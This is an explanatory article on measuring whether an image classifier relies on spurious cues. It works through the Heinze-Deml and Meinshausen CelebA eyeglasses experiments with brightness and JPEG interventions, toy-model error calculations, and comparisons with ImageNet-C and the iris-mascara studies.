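# Brightness-shifted test sets as a measure of whether an image classifier relies on a spurious cue

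## Why ordinary test error does not show what a classifier has learned

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, for example "glasses" or "no glasses". Developers collect pictures whose labels they already know, the training data, and an algorithm sets the program's rule by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. A program with enough internal numbers can do this by memorising the labels, so a good score on the training data is weak evidence that it can label new pictures. Developers therefore hold back some labelled pictures, the test data, and count the mistakes there. The misclassification rate is the share of test images that get the wrong label, so 50 mistakes in 1,000 images make 5%. Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that machine learning "turns on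 one simple trick", which is to split the data into training and test sets.

The misclassification rate measures how often a classifier is wrong, but not which features of the images its answers depend on. A classifier that detects eyeglasses might rely on the frames and lenses, or on something that merely tends to occur with them, such as a bright image. One can distinguish these cases by changing the brightness of the test images and measuring the error again. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, did this with photographs of celebrities' faces.

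### A hidden common cause

Brightness and eyewear can be correlated without being directly connected. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give the example of a collection of photographs, some taken outdoors and some indoors. Outdoor photographs tend to be brighter, and people wear sunglasses more often outdoors. The location is a common cause of both, but it is not recorded, because the data contain only the pictures and their labels.

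An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that half the photographs are taken outdoors, that 80% of the outdoor ones and 20% of the indoor ones show glasses, and that 90% of the outdoor ones and 10% of the indoor ones are bright. Suppose also that brightness and glasses are unrelated within each group. Then 74% of bright photographs show glasses, and a rule that predicts glasses for every bright photograph and no glasses for every dark one is wrong only 26% of the time, without using the face at all. Brightness would not help someone who already knew whether a photograph was taken outdoors or indoors, since an outdoor photograph has an 80% chance of showing glasses whether it is bright or dark.

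Brightness is a spurious attribute here, meaning a property of the image that accompanies the label in the training data but does not define it. Such attributes can arise from a common cause or from the way people assemble a dataset. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the second source in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* with a collection of film reviews restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the restriction alone creates an association between genre and rating in the sample.

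### Why a matching test set does not help

Developers usually make the test set by splitting one collection at random. The test photographs then have the same mixture of places as the training photographs, so the crude brightness rule has the same 26% error on both. On such a test set, using the spurious attribute, brightness, also lowers the error of a better classifier that uses the frames, because brightness favors the correct answer more often than not when hair or shadow hides them.

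A second invented collection might come from a town where people put on glasses to read indoors and take them off to go out. Glasses appear in 20% of its outdoor photographs and 80% of its indoor ones, and the brightness rule is wrong on 74% of the images. No one could have predicted this from the first test set.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example of the same kind. They trained a simple neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, since the network could classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A test set with the same positions cannot show which rule the network learned. When they put the shapes elsewhere,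 the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position.

Standard training does not prevent a classifier from relying on a spurious cue. It minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the answers are from the labels, over all training images. Ye, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) that this average ignores the spurious attribute, and that the classifier will favour the attribute when it is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn. The average also doesn't show which kinds of image the classifier gets wrong. In the first invented collection, the brightness rule is right on every bright photograph with glasses and every dark one without, and wrong on every bright photograph without glasses and every dark one with them.

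Classifiers with equal test scores can still have learned different things. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this *underspecification* and examines it in production-grade systems for images, medical scans, text and health records. The researchers varied arbitrary training choices, such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random steps), without changing ordinary test performance. The resulting models behaved differently from one another on stress tests, each of which probes one practically relevant kind of variation.

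### Gender from the iris, or from mascara

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen introduce the problem with a case from biometrics. Several research groups had reported that a program could predict a person's gender from iris texture, some with accuracies above 90%. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) checked a public dataset of 3,000 near-infrared eye images for mascara and eyeliner. They found eye makeup in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's.

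Mascara can affect a classifier that predicts gender from iris images, because the software that cuts the iris out of the picture leaves bits of eyelash behind, and mascara makes lashes thicker and darker. The average brightness of the image separated men from women wearing make-up with better than 60% accuracy, but it separated men from women without make-up no better than chance. A neural network trained on everybody was most accurate on the women with make-up and least accurate on the women without. Kuehlkamp and colleagues also gave a network only the outline of the area that the software had masked out as lid or lash, with no iris texture, and it still reached about 60% accuracy, close to what networks achieved on the iris images themselves.

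Some of the high accuracies in earlier work came instead from having the same people in the training and test data. In one comparison, accuracy was 77% with this overlap and 61% without it.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen say that in this case the systems would mostly learn to detect cosmetics. The original study concludes more cautiously that, with mascara in the dataset, it is "hard to know" how much the classifier learns from the iris and how much from the mascara. A follow-up with 6,240 images, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (2018), makes the stronger claim more plausible. When Kuehlkamp and Bowyer left women with make-up out of the training data but kept them in the test data, the accuracy of their best network fell from 80.8% to 69.0% on images of the whole eye region and from 63.4% to 56.3% on iris images. Leaving out the women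 without make-up instead lowered accuracy much less, to 77.5% and 61.6%, so a shortage of training images explains at most part of the fall. They then masked the places where lids and lashes tend to intrude, and accuracy on iris images fell from 64% to 53%, near chance. Masking also removes information, which might explain this drop, but a region of similar size that was mostly not iris gave better predictions than the iris region did.

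So most of the signal seems to come from around the iris, and much of it from make-up. Make-up's exact share is harder to establish because these comparisons are largely between different women, who may differ in more than their make-up.

### Core features, spurious attributes and interventions

A cleaner comparison needs an account of how a photograph comes about. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen give one as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The table lists the graph's parts.

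| Part of the graph | What determines it | In the eyeglasses example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | the hidden setting, and chance | glasses or no glasses |
| Identity | the label, and chance | which person the photograph shows |
| Core features | label and identity | the glasses on that person's face |
| Style features | label, identity and chance, plus an outside change | brightness |
| Image | core features and style features | the pixels |

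The arrow runs from label to identity because the label is sampled first, then a person with that label. This direction looks odd because people exist before they put on glasses, but the method works equally well with the arrow reversed.

A core feature is a property whose distribution within each class stays the same across settings. For example, people with glasses have glasses on their faces both indoors and outdoors. The paper's term for a spurious attribute is "style feature", and an outside change Δ also affects it, so that style = k(Y, ID, ε) + Δ, where Y is the label, ID the identity, ε chance variation, and k a function. Brightness is a style feature here. If Δ differs between settings, the distribution of brightness among people with glasses differs too, while the distribution of the core features stays the same.

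An intervention deliberately changes one attribute of an image while leaving the label and the other attributes alone. In the graph, this means choosing Δ. Intervening differs from observing that two quantities are correlated. The number of storks may help predict a region's birth rate, but Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues note in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that a politician who wants more births should not bring in more storks.

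In the causal diagram, the label causes the image, although a classifier infers the label from the image. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and illustrate it with handwriting, where someone's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. Similarly, a person puts on glasses and the camera then records them. If "label" instead meant the verdict of someone who looked at the finished photograph, the image would be a cause of the label, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concede in a footnote. This distinction matters for the experiment because no later change of brightness can make a label wrong if it records what was in front of the camera, whereas a viewer might have given a different label to a photograph that had been made dark enough.

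A model that predicts an effect from its causes can stay valid however strongly someone changes those causes. An image classifier lacks this guarantee because it predicts the label from pixels, which are effects of the label. We also wouldn't want a classifier to give the same answer after every possible change to the pixels, since some changes erase the glasses it is meant to detect.

### When is an attribute spurious?

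The graph does not determine which features belong on which side. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of being an elephant, or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. Grey is a sensible feature to use for sorting wildlife photographs, but it is spurious for a program that should also recognise the patchwork elephant of a children's book. Gender is the label in the iris studies but a spurious attribute in *DDB* (2025), a paper on classifying celebrities as blond or not blond, because most of the blond people in the dataset are women.

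In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found causal definitions in 12 of them. Far more papers called a correlation spurious if it failed to hold on new data (126) or was irrelevant to the task (104). These definitions can conflict with the statistical one. For example, tides and the brightness of the night are related only through the moon, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet it is stable enough to be useful for prediction.

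In eyeglass detection, brightness is one of the easier cues to identify as spurious. Making a photograph brighter does not change whether the person in it is wearing glasses, so a user who wants to know about glasses has little reason to accept an answer that changes with brightness.

### Changing the attribute alone

A classifier may not use brightness even if brightness correlates with glasses in the training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with the label from those the trained model exploits, which may be only a subset. Finding out which attributes a model exploits requires testing the model itself.

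Veitch and colleagues describe the general form of such a test for text. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the program's prediction of whether the review is favourable. Formally, if X(z) is the input as it would have been with the irrelevant attribute set to z, the prediction should be the same for X(z) and X(z′) for any two values z and z′.

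An experimenter can make labeled test photographs brighter or darker by a chosen amount, leave the faces and labels unchanged, and compare the misclassification rates. A classifier trained to detect glasses should make about as many mistakes as before if it responds only to the glasses, but more if it responds to brightness and the brightness points to the wrong label. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use four versions of the test set to compare ordinary training with their own method, which discourages the classifier from giving different answers for photographs of the same person.

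## How the brightness test sets are built and how to read their errors

The photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as eyeglasses. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used 20,000 images for training and 5,344 for testing. The original portraits may contain some link between brightness and glasses, but nobody controlled its strength, so Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen created their own. They brightened every training photograph with glasses and darkened every one without, which imitates a collection where most photographs with glasses were taken outdoors.

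### The brightness formula

They edited the photographs with ImageMagick, a free image-editing program. Its "modulate" command takes three percentages, for brightness, saturation and hue, and a value of 100 leaves that property alone. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen kept saturation and hue at 100 and set the brightness b separately for each photograph:

b = [100 + y·e]₊

Here y is +1 if the person wears glasses and −1 if not. The brackets with the plus sign turn any negative result into zero. The random number e is never negative and comes from an exponential distribution with mean β, so the chance that it exceeds x is exp(−x/β). Small changes are the most common, larger ones are steadily rarer, and there is no upper limit.

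Suppose β is 20 and the draw for one photograph gives e = 15. If the person wears glasses, b is 115 and the command multiplies the lightness of every pixel by 1.15. If the person doesn't, b is 85 and the multiplier is 0.85. A pixel's lightness is the average of the largest and smallest of its red, green and blue values, according to ImageMagick's *command line options*. A grey pixel with 50% lightness would go to 57.5% in the brightened photograph and 42.5% in the darkened one. Because the command multiplies lightness, a black pixel stays black, and a light photograph changes more than a dark one.

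### What β means in practice

β is the intervention strength, and its unit is percentage points of the multiplier b. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used values of 5, 10 and 20. The figures below follow from the exponential distribution.

| | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average b with glasses | 105 | 110 | 120 |
| Average b without glasses | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Median change, in points | 3.5 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
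| Photographs that change by less than 5 points | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| Change that one photograph in ten exceeds, in points | 11.5 | 23 | 46 |
| Darkened photographs that go fully black | almost none | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The class averages are 2β apart, so at β = 20 the gap is 40 points. Turning negative values into zero narrows it by about a tenth of a point. The median change is β times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69β, which is well below the mean of β because a few very large changes pull the mean up. At β = 20, half the photographs change by less than 14 points and one in twenty by less than one point, while about one in twelve changes by more than 50.

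A photograph turns fully black when e reaches 100, which has a probability of exp(−100/β). At β = 20 this is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. If half of the 5,344 test photographs show no glasses, a test set that darkens that class will have about 18 fully black photographs. Nobody could tell whether these photographs show glasses, but they can change the overall error rate by at most about a third of a percentage point. More photographs are only partly darkened, but enough to make glasses hard to see.

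The multiplier b is always at least 100 for photographs with glasses and at most 100 for those without, so anyone who knew b could almost always infer the label, even at β = 5. But the classifier receives only the edited pixels, and portraits differ in brightness before any editing. Suppose a portrait with an average lightness of 40% shows a person with glasses, and one with an average lightness of 60% shows a person without. A 14-point change in b raises the first to 45.6% and lowers the second to 51.6%, so the brightened photograph is still the darker of the two.

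Thus only natural variation in brightness hides the label, and a larger β makes the label easier to detect despite this variation. Brightening may also leave traces other than a change in average lightness. Pixels near white can't become much lighter, so strong brightening can turn a pale cheek or a window into a flat white patch. A network could learn to recognise such patches as well as the overall brightness. The same intervention produces both cues, so results on these test sets can't show which one a network uses.

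### The four test sets

The table gives b for each class in the four versions of the test photographs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen say only that every image in the all-brightened set becomes brighter, so the values for that set are based on the assumption that the amount of brightening follows the same distribution as elsewhere.

| Test set | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, aligned | 100 + e | 100 − e |
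| 2, flipped | 100 − e | 100 + e |
| 3, unmodified | 100 | 100 |
| 4, all-brightened | 100 + e | 100 + e |

The aligned test set repeats the training conditions, as an ordinary test set does, so a classifier that uses brightness should do well on it and badly on the flipped set. The method mainly compares the error rates on these two sets, because the typical size of the brightness change is the same in both and only its direction differs.

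The unmodified test set lacks the artificial brightness cue. Its photographs all have b = 100, midway between the two class averages in training, so brightness does not systematically favour either class. The photographs still vary naturally in brightness, but this variation is unrelated, or nearly unrelated, to the label. A classifier that still relies on it will mistake some images of each class for the other.

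In the all-brightened test set, every photograph has the brightness that went with glasses in training, so the cue is misleading only for people without glasses. A classifier that relies on brightness should report glasses on bare faces but seldom miss glasses that are there. The overall misclassification rate doesn't show this imbalance, so one should count the two kinds of error separately.

The table also shows that the all-brightened set contains no new kind of photograph. Its pictures with glasses are treated as in the aligned set, and its pictures without glasses are treated as in the flipped set. For any classifier, the error rate on this set is therefore a weighted average of the aligned error for people with glasses and the flipped error for people without, apart from chance differences in the random draws. Someone who already had the aligned and flipped errors for each class could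 work it out without running the test.

The same reasoning gives the error rate on a test set that Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen did not include, in which every photograph is darkened. The error rates on the all-darkened and all-brightened sets must add up to the same total as those on the aligned and flipped sets. If a classifier were wrong on 5% of the aligned set, 45% of the flipped set and 30% of the all-brightened set, it would be wrong on 20% of the all-darkened set.

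With 5,344 photographs and a true error rate of 25%, the measured rate will fall within about 1.2 points of the true rate 95% of the time. At a true rate of 6%, the margin is about 0.6 points. A half-point difference between error rates could therefore easily be due to chance, but a twenty-point gap between the aligned and flipped sets is far outside these margins.

### The same design with image quality

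Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen built a parallel experiment with image compression. JPEG, a common file format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, and lower quality settings discard more. For each training photograph with glasses, they drew a quality value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean μ of 30, 40 or 50, and saved the picture at that quality. They left photographs without glasses unchanged. They write that the difference is barely visible to the human eye.

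Unlike with β, a lower μ means a stronger intervention. The spread of compression quality stays at 10 for every μ, whereas the spread of the brightness change grows in proportion to β. At μ = 30, about 95% of the compressed photographs have a quality between 10 and 50.

In the aligned test set, photographs with glasses are again compressed to reduce their quality. In the flipped set, only those without glasses are compressed. All photographs are unchanged in the unmodified set, and all are compressed in the last set, the counterpart of the all-brightened one.

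In the brightness experiment, training alters both classes, and the brightness of the unmodified set lies between them, favoring neither. In the quality experiment, training alters only the photographs with glasses, so an unaltered photograph signals a face without glasses. A classifier that relies on image quality should therefore make many errors on both the unmodified and the fully compressed sets, mostly missing real glasses in the first and mostly reporting false ones in the second.

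The error rates on the unmodified and fully compressed sets must also add up to the same total as those on the aligned and flipped sets, again apart from chance. This is because the unmodified set combines the flipped treatment of people with glasses and the aligned treatment of people without, and the fully compressed set combines the other two halves. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of the aligned set and 45% of the flipped set, its error rates on the other two must sum to about 50%, though the equation does not determine how they divide.

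Saving a photograph again as a JPEG can leave traces whatever the quality setting. In the brightness experiment, the editing command ran on both classes, so such traces don't distinguish them. In the quality experiment, it ran on only one class, so a network might detect that the file had been saved again, as well as the loss of detail. This hardly matters for whether the classifier uses something other than the glasses, but it does matter for a claim that the classifier responds to blurred detail in particular.

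### Fixed severity levels in ImageNet-C

Many tests of image classifiers also change brightness, but for another purpose. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, has five severity levels, so every picture has 75 altered versions. Brightness is one of the 15 and represents changes in daylight.

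The exact amounts are in the benchmark's software. yamle, a software library with an adapted copy of that code, adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 to the "value" of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Value here means the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue components. The change goes only upwards, and every picture at a given level gets the same addition. (For pictures of 32 pixels or less, the additions are smaller and run from 0.05 to 0.3.)

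The ImageNet-C operation adds to a pixel's value, whereas ImageMagick's default operation multiplies its lightness, so the two change colours differently. Adding 0.1 turns a black pixel dark grey, but multiplication leaves it black. A pure red pixel already has the highest possible value, so the ImageNet-C operation leaves it unchanged. Its lightness is only 50%, so a multiplier of 1.2 makes it paler. A severity level therefore has no exact equivalent in β.

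A rough comparison is possible at half of full brightness, where adding 0.1 to a pixel is the same as multiplying it by 1.2, and adding 0.5 is the same as multiplying it by 2. At β = 20, 37% of the brightened portraits change by more than severity 1, 14% by more than severity 2, and 0.7% by more than severity 5. At β = 5, fewer than 2% exceed severity 1. By this measure, most of the brightness changes in the face experiment are milder than the mildest level of ImageNet-C.

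JPEG quality is easier to compare because both designs use the same kind of setting. For full-size pictures, yamle uses qualities of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7, so even the strongest condition in the face experiment, which has a mean of 30, is on average gentler than severity 1. For pictures 64 pixels across, yamle's qualities range from 65 down to 25, and a mean of 30 lies between the two most severe levels. The face network received images of 64 by 48 pixels, so the right comparison depends on whether the images were compressed before or after they were shrunk.

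Five fixed levels also sample the possible changes differently from a random draw. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared ImageNet-C with pictures whose corruption settings were drawn uniformly at random. Most of the ImageNet-C brightness pictures scored between 0.4 and 0.8 for visible change, and most of the randomly drawn ones between 0.6 and 0.9. The fixed levels also left parts of the range empty, which can bias results, according to the paper. The exponential draw leaves no such gaps, but most of its changes are small, so an average over it mainly reflects small changes.

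Severity numbers are not evenly spaced or comparable between benchmarks. *RESBev* (2026), a paper on camera systems that build an overhead view of a scene, brightens images by factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2 and darkens them by factors of 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3. The second and third darkening levels are almost the same, and both are much darker than the first. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the highest level, because the corruption often obscures the object to be classified.

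The main difference is that ImageNet-C alters all pictures in the same way, whatever their label, so its brightness pictures resemble the all-brightened test set. It has no counterpart to the flipped set, because nobody has tied brightness to the label in the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, since the benchmark should measure how a network performs on changes that are new to it. In the face experiment, by contrast, the classifier has seen thousands of brightened portraits in training, but never a brightened face without glasses.

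For each kind of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over the five levels and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. The newer ResNet-50 scores 57% on brightness. On unaltered pictures, it is wrong 23.9% of the time and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so nearly all of its advantage on bright pictures is also present on unaltered ones. For this reason, the paper includes a second score that subtracts each network's error on unaltered pictures before dividing.

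### A worked example

A toy model lets us calculate the expected results on the four test sets. Suppose half the people wear glasses and a classifier receives only two measurements of each photograph. One is a core feature, such as how strongly the picture resembles one with frames and lenses, and the other is brightness.

core = y + noise

brightness = y·d + noise

As before, y is +1 with glasses and −1 without. The two noise terms are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The number d corresponds to β and measures how far the intervention moves each class, in units of the natural variation in brightness. At d = 1, the two measurements are equally informative.

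The best rule for the training data compares how probable the two measurements are with glasses and without. For normal noise, the logarithm of that ratio is 2·core + 2d·brightness. The classifier should therefore answer "glasses" whenever

core + d·brightness > 0.

No other rule, linear or not, makes fewer mistakes under training conditions. The weight on brightness is d, so the rule relies more on brightness when brightness is more strongly linked to the class in the training data.

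The sum core + d·brightness has a standard deviation of √(1 + d²) in every test set. In the aligned set, its mean is y(1 + d²). The classifier makes a mistake when noise moves the sum across zero, which happens with probability Φ(−√(1 + d²)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number is below x. In the flipped set, brightness has mean −y·d, so the sum has mean y(1 − d²). In the unmodified set, brightness is pure noise, so the sum has mean y. In the all-brightened set, the sum has mean y + d², which matches the aligned set for people with glasses and the flipped set for people without.

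| Test set | Probability of a mistake | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Φ(−√(1 + d²)) | 13% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Flipped | Φ(−(1 − d²)/√(1 + d²)) | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| Unmodified | Φ(−1/√(1 + d²)) | 19% | 24% | 33% |
| All-brightened | average of aligned and flipped | 19% | 29% | 46% |

A classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify Φ(−1), or 15.9%, of every test set at every d. This is the baseline for the numbers in the table.

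At d = 1, using brightness cuts the error on the aligned set from 15.9% to 7.9%. On the flipped set it raises the error to 50%, because the two measurements have equal weight and now contradict each other. This happens even though the classifier uses the core feature as much as before. At d = 2, brightness outweighs the core feature, and the error on the flipped set rises to about 90%.

An error of 50% on the flipped set therefore doesn't indicate that a classifier ignores the glasses. A classifier that ignored them and used only brightness would be wrong on 84% of the flipped set at d = 1 and on 50% of both the unmodified and the all-brightened sets. On the aligned set it would be wrong 15.9% of the time, the same as the classifier that uses only the core feature.

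The loss on the flipped set is always larger than the gain on the aligned set. When the link is weak (small d), the expressions inside Φ are close to −(1 + d²/2) for the aligned set, −(1 − 3d²/2) for the flipped set, and −(1 − d²/2) for the unmodified and all-brightened sets. The slope of Φ near −1 is about 0.242, so compared with the baseline of 15.9%, the aligned error is lower by about 0.121d², the unmodified and all-brightened errors are higher by the same amount, and the flipped error is higher by three times as much. At d = 0.5, 0.121d² is about 3 percentage points, which gives errors of 13%, 19%, 19% and 25%, in agreement with the table. The ratio of loss to gain grows for stronger links, to about four at d = 1 and about five at d = 2.

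The error rate on the unmodified set is higher than the baseline, even though nothing in the set is misleading, because the classifier still adds brightness to its sum and brightness now contributes only noise. The error rate is the same for people with and without glasses, at 24% for each when d = 1.

On the all-brightened set, the overall error rate at d = 1 is 29%, not much higher, but errors are far more common on bare faces. The classifier misses 7.9% of the real glasses and reports glasses on 50% of the bare faces. At d = 2 the figures are 1.3% and 91%. If accuracy had dropped generally, for instance because bright pictures are harder to read, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to be concentrated in one class. The split by class is therefore better evidence of reliance on brightness than the overall rate, but it isn't conclusive, since overexposure might make bare faces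 look more like faces with glasses.

The model simplifies the real experiment, where the brightness changes are exponential and multiply the lightness, the neural network is not limited to a weighted sum, and strong darkening can damage the core feature itself. The exact percentages therefore do not carry over to portraits. The order of the errors should carry over more reliably, with the aligned set lowest, the flipped set highest and the other two in between.

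### Retraining at a new strength, or only testing at one

Each column of the last table changes two things at once. A larger d strengthens the link in the training data, so the classifier gives brightness more weight. It also moves the test photographs further. One can separate these effects by training at one strength and testing at another. If w is the strength in training and t the strength in the flipped test set, the probability of a mistake is

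Φ(−(1 − w·t)/√(1 + w²)).

| | Flipped test at 0.5 | Flipped test at 1 | Flipped test at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| Trained at 1 | 36% | 50% | 76% |
| Trained at 2 | 50% | 67% | 91% |

A classifier trained at strength 1 is wrong on 50% of a flipped test set at the same strength. If the test strength rises to 2 and the classifier is not retrained, the error rises to 76%, although the classifier's reliance on brightness is unchanged. Retraining at strength 2 as well raises the error to 91%, and only this last increase of 15 percentage points comes from greater reliance on brightness.

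In the two columns for weaker tests, a classifier trained at 2 and tested at 0.5 has the same 50% error as one trained at 0.5 and tested at 2, even though the first gives brightness four times as much weight. A flipped error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the training and test strengths, and a comparison of two classifiers is fair only if it uses the same test for both.

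Testing at ever greater strengths would not resolve this question, because in this model any positive weight on brightness eventually causes failure. With a weight of only 0.01, brightness cancels the core feature when t reaches 100, and beyond that the classifier is wrong more often than right. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a general version for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. Under their assumptions, pooled training, which treats every image as a separate example, gives the style features some weight with probability 1. The trained classifier's loss then has no upper bound under arbitrarily strong interventions.

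Their proof starts by supposing that the trained classifier gives style no weight. Training has minimized the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight would have to be exactly zero. But the slope depends on the random style values in the training images, which vary continuously, so the probability that it is exactly zero is 0. Even a chance association in a finite sample is therefore enough to give style some weight. The theorem does not give the size of this weight, and a tiny one may never matter at the style strengths that occur in practice.

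Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen raise β in the training and test photographs together. Their comparison between β = 5 and β = 20 therefore moves along the diagonal of the table, where stronger reliance and a harder test both raise the flipped error. Training classifiers at each β and testing them all on the same flipped set, with its β fixed, would measure the change in reliance alone.

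## Error rates measured in the brightness and image-quality experiments

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a small convolutional network, which slides filters across an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The network takes colour images of 64 by 48 pixels and has four layers of filters, with 16, 32, 64 and 128 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each of these layers halves the height and width, leaving a 4 by 3 grid after the fourth. A fifth layer turns the 1,536 numbers on that grid into a probability for each label.

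The classifier has roughly 270,000 adjustable weights for 20,000 training photographs, enough to memorise many labels. Brightness is an easy cue to pick up because changing it affects nearly the whole picture, whereas the rim of a pair of glasses is only about a pixel wide at this image size.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared pooled training with training that adds the conditional variance penalty, a term that grows when the network gives different outputs for images in the same group. The two methods were otherwise the same. Both adjusted the weights after each batch of 120 photographs and included an ordinary penalty on large weights. They trained each network five times on the same data and averaged the error rates. Averaging reduces the effects of random starting weights and image order, but a different selection of photographs might still give somewhat different error rates.

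### The main results

A group consists of different photographs of the same person with the same label if the intervention is unknown, or a photograph and a copy that differs only in the attribute being changed if it is known. The group count c is the total number of images across all groups, excluding the first image in each. The table gives brightness results for β = 20 and c = 2,000, and JPEG results for a mean quality of 30 and c = 5,000.

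| Attribute | Training | Aligned set | Flipped set | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | pooled | 4% | 37% | 33 |
| Brightness | penalty, unknown intervention | 6% | 25% | 19 |
| JPEG quality | pooled | 2% | 65% | 63 |
| JPEG quality | penalty, unknown intervention | 13% | 28% | 15 |
| JPEG quality | penalty, known intervention | 7% | 13% | 6 |

(The figure in the journal version gives 29% instead of 28%.) Pooled training had about the same error rates in both JPEG experiments. Adding compressed copies of photographs with glasses did not lower its error rates, because low quality was still correlated with glasses in the enlarged training data.

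The aligned and flipped sets show the same faces. If a network's error rate is 33 points higher on the flipped set, its answer must therefore change for at least 33% of the test photographs (about 1,760 of 5,344) when only the brightness changes. For JPEG quality, the pooled network's answer changes for at least 63% of the photographs.

An error rate of 65% is worse than guessing if the two classes are equally large. They probably are, because in a smaller experiment the same researchers used balanced validation and test sets of 2,766 and 2,578 photographs, which add up to exactly 5,344. In the flipped set, the glasses indicate one label and the image quality indicates the other. The pooled network more often gives the label that matches the quality, so it relies on quality more than on the glasses. With brightness as the cue, the error rate is 37%, so most labels still match the glasses.

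This does not show that classifiers generally rely more on JPEG quality than on brightness, since the two interventions have no common scale of strength. The brightness changes also vary more between photographs. Even at β = 20, many photographs barely change, so flipping the direction of the shift makes little difference to them. The 37% error rate averages these photographs with others that change a great deal, and the error is probably higher among those that change more.

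### How much weight the cue has

A rough calculation puts the cue and the glasses on one scale. Suppose the network computes a score for each photograph, and the score is the sum of an effect g of the glasses, an effect s of the cue, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two effects add up in the aligned set and oppose each other in the flipped set, so

aligned error = Φ(−(g + s)) and flipped error = Φ(−(g − s)),

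where Φ(x) is again the chance that a standard normal number is below x. Two measured error rates are enough to solve for g and s. For pooled training with brightness, an aligned error of 4% means g + s = 1.75, and a flipped error of 37% means g − s = 0.33. This gives g = 1.04 and s = 0.71.

| Attribute and training | Effect of glasses, g | Effect of cue, s | s as a share of g |
|---|---|---|---|
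| Brightness, pooled | 1.04 | 0.71 | 68% |
| Brightness, penalty, unknown | 1.11 | 0.44 | 39% |
| JPEG, pooled | 0.83 | 1.22 | 146% |
| JPEG, penalty, unknown | 0.85 | 0.27 | 32% |
| JPEG, penalty, known | 1.30 | 0.17 | 13% |

The numbers are only approximate, because the exponential brightness changes don't fit the assumption of normal noise well, but they do show that an error below 50% is compatible with heavy reliance on the cue. In the pooled network, brightness has about two-thirds of the effect of the glasses.

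A known intervention gives better results than an unknown one on both JPEG test sets, perhaps because the glasses have a much larger effect when the groups contain copies of one photograph. The cue has little effect in either case. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen explain that different photographs of one person vary in many ways, which makes it harder to single out image quality. A penalty on such groups also pushes the network to give the same output for different poses, expressions and backgrounds, so the network may lose some useful detail.

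Even with a known intervention, the error rises from 7% to 13%. One possible reason is that both photographs in a pair are compressed, with quality values drawn from the same distribution around 30. The flipped set contains uncompressed photographs of people with glasses, and the training data has no such photographs. The network therefore has to extrapolate from small differences in quality to a larger one.

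### Is the penalised classifier "hardly affected"?

In the experiment that uses photographs of the same person, the penalised classifier's error rises from 6% to 25% when the direction of the brightness change is reversed, so at least 19% of the photographs get a different answer. The pooled network's two error rates differ by 33 points, so the penalty closes 14 points of that gap, which is less than half. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen nevertheless write that changes in brightness leave the penalised classifier's performance "hardly affected" in this experiment.

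The same phrase appears in the paper's appendix and in an earlier version of the paper, where it describes the known brightness intervention. It probably suits that case better, because known interventions gave the best results in both experiments. For the unknown intervention, a more accurate description is that the penalty substantially reduces reliance on brightness but does not remove it.

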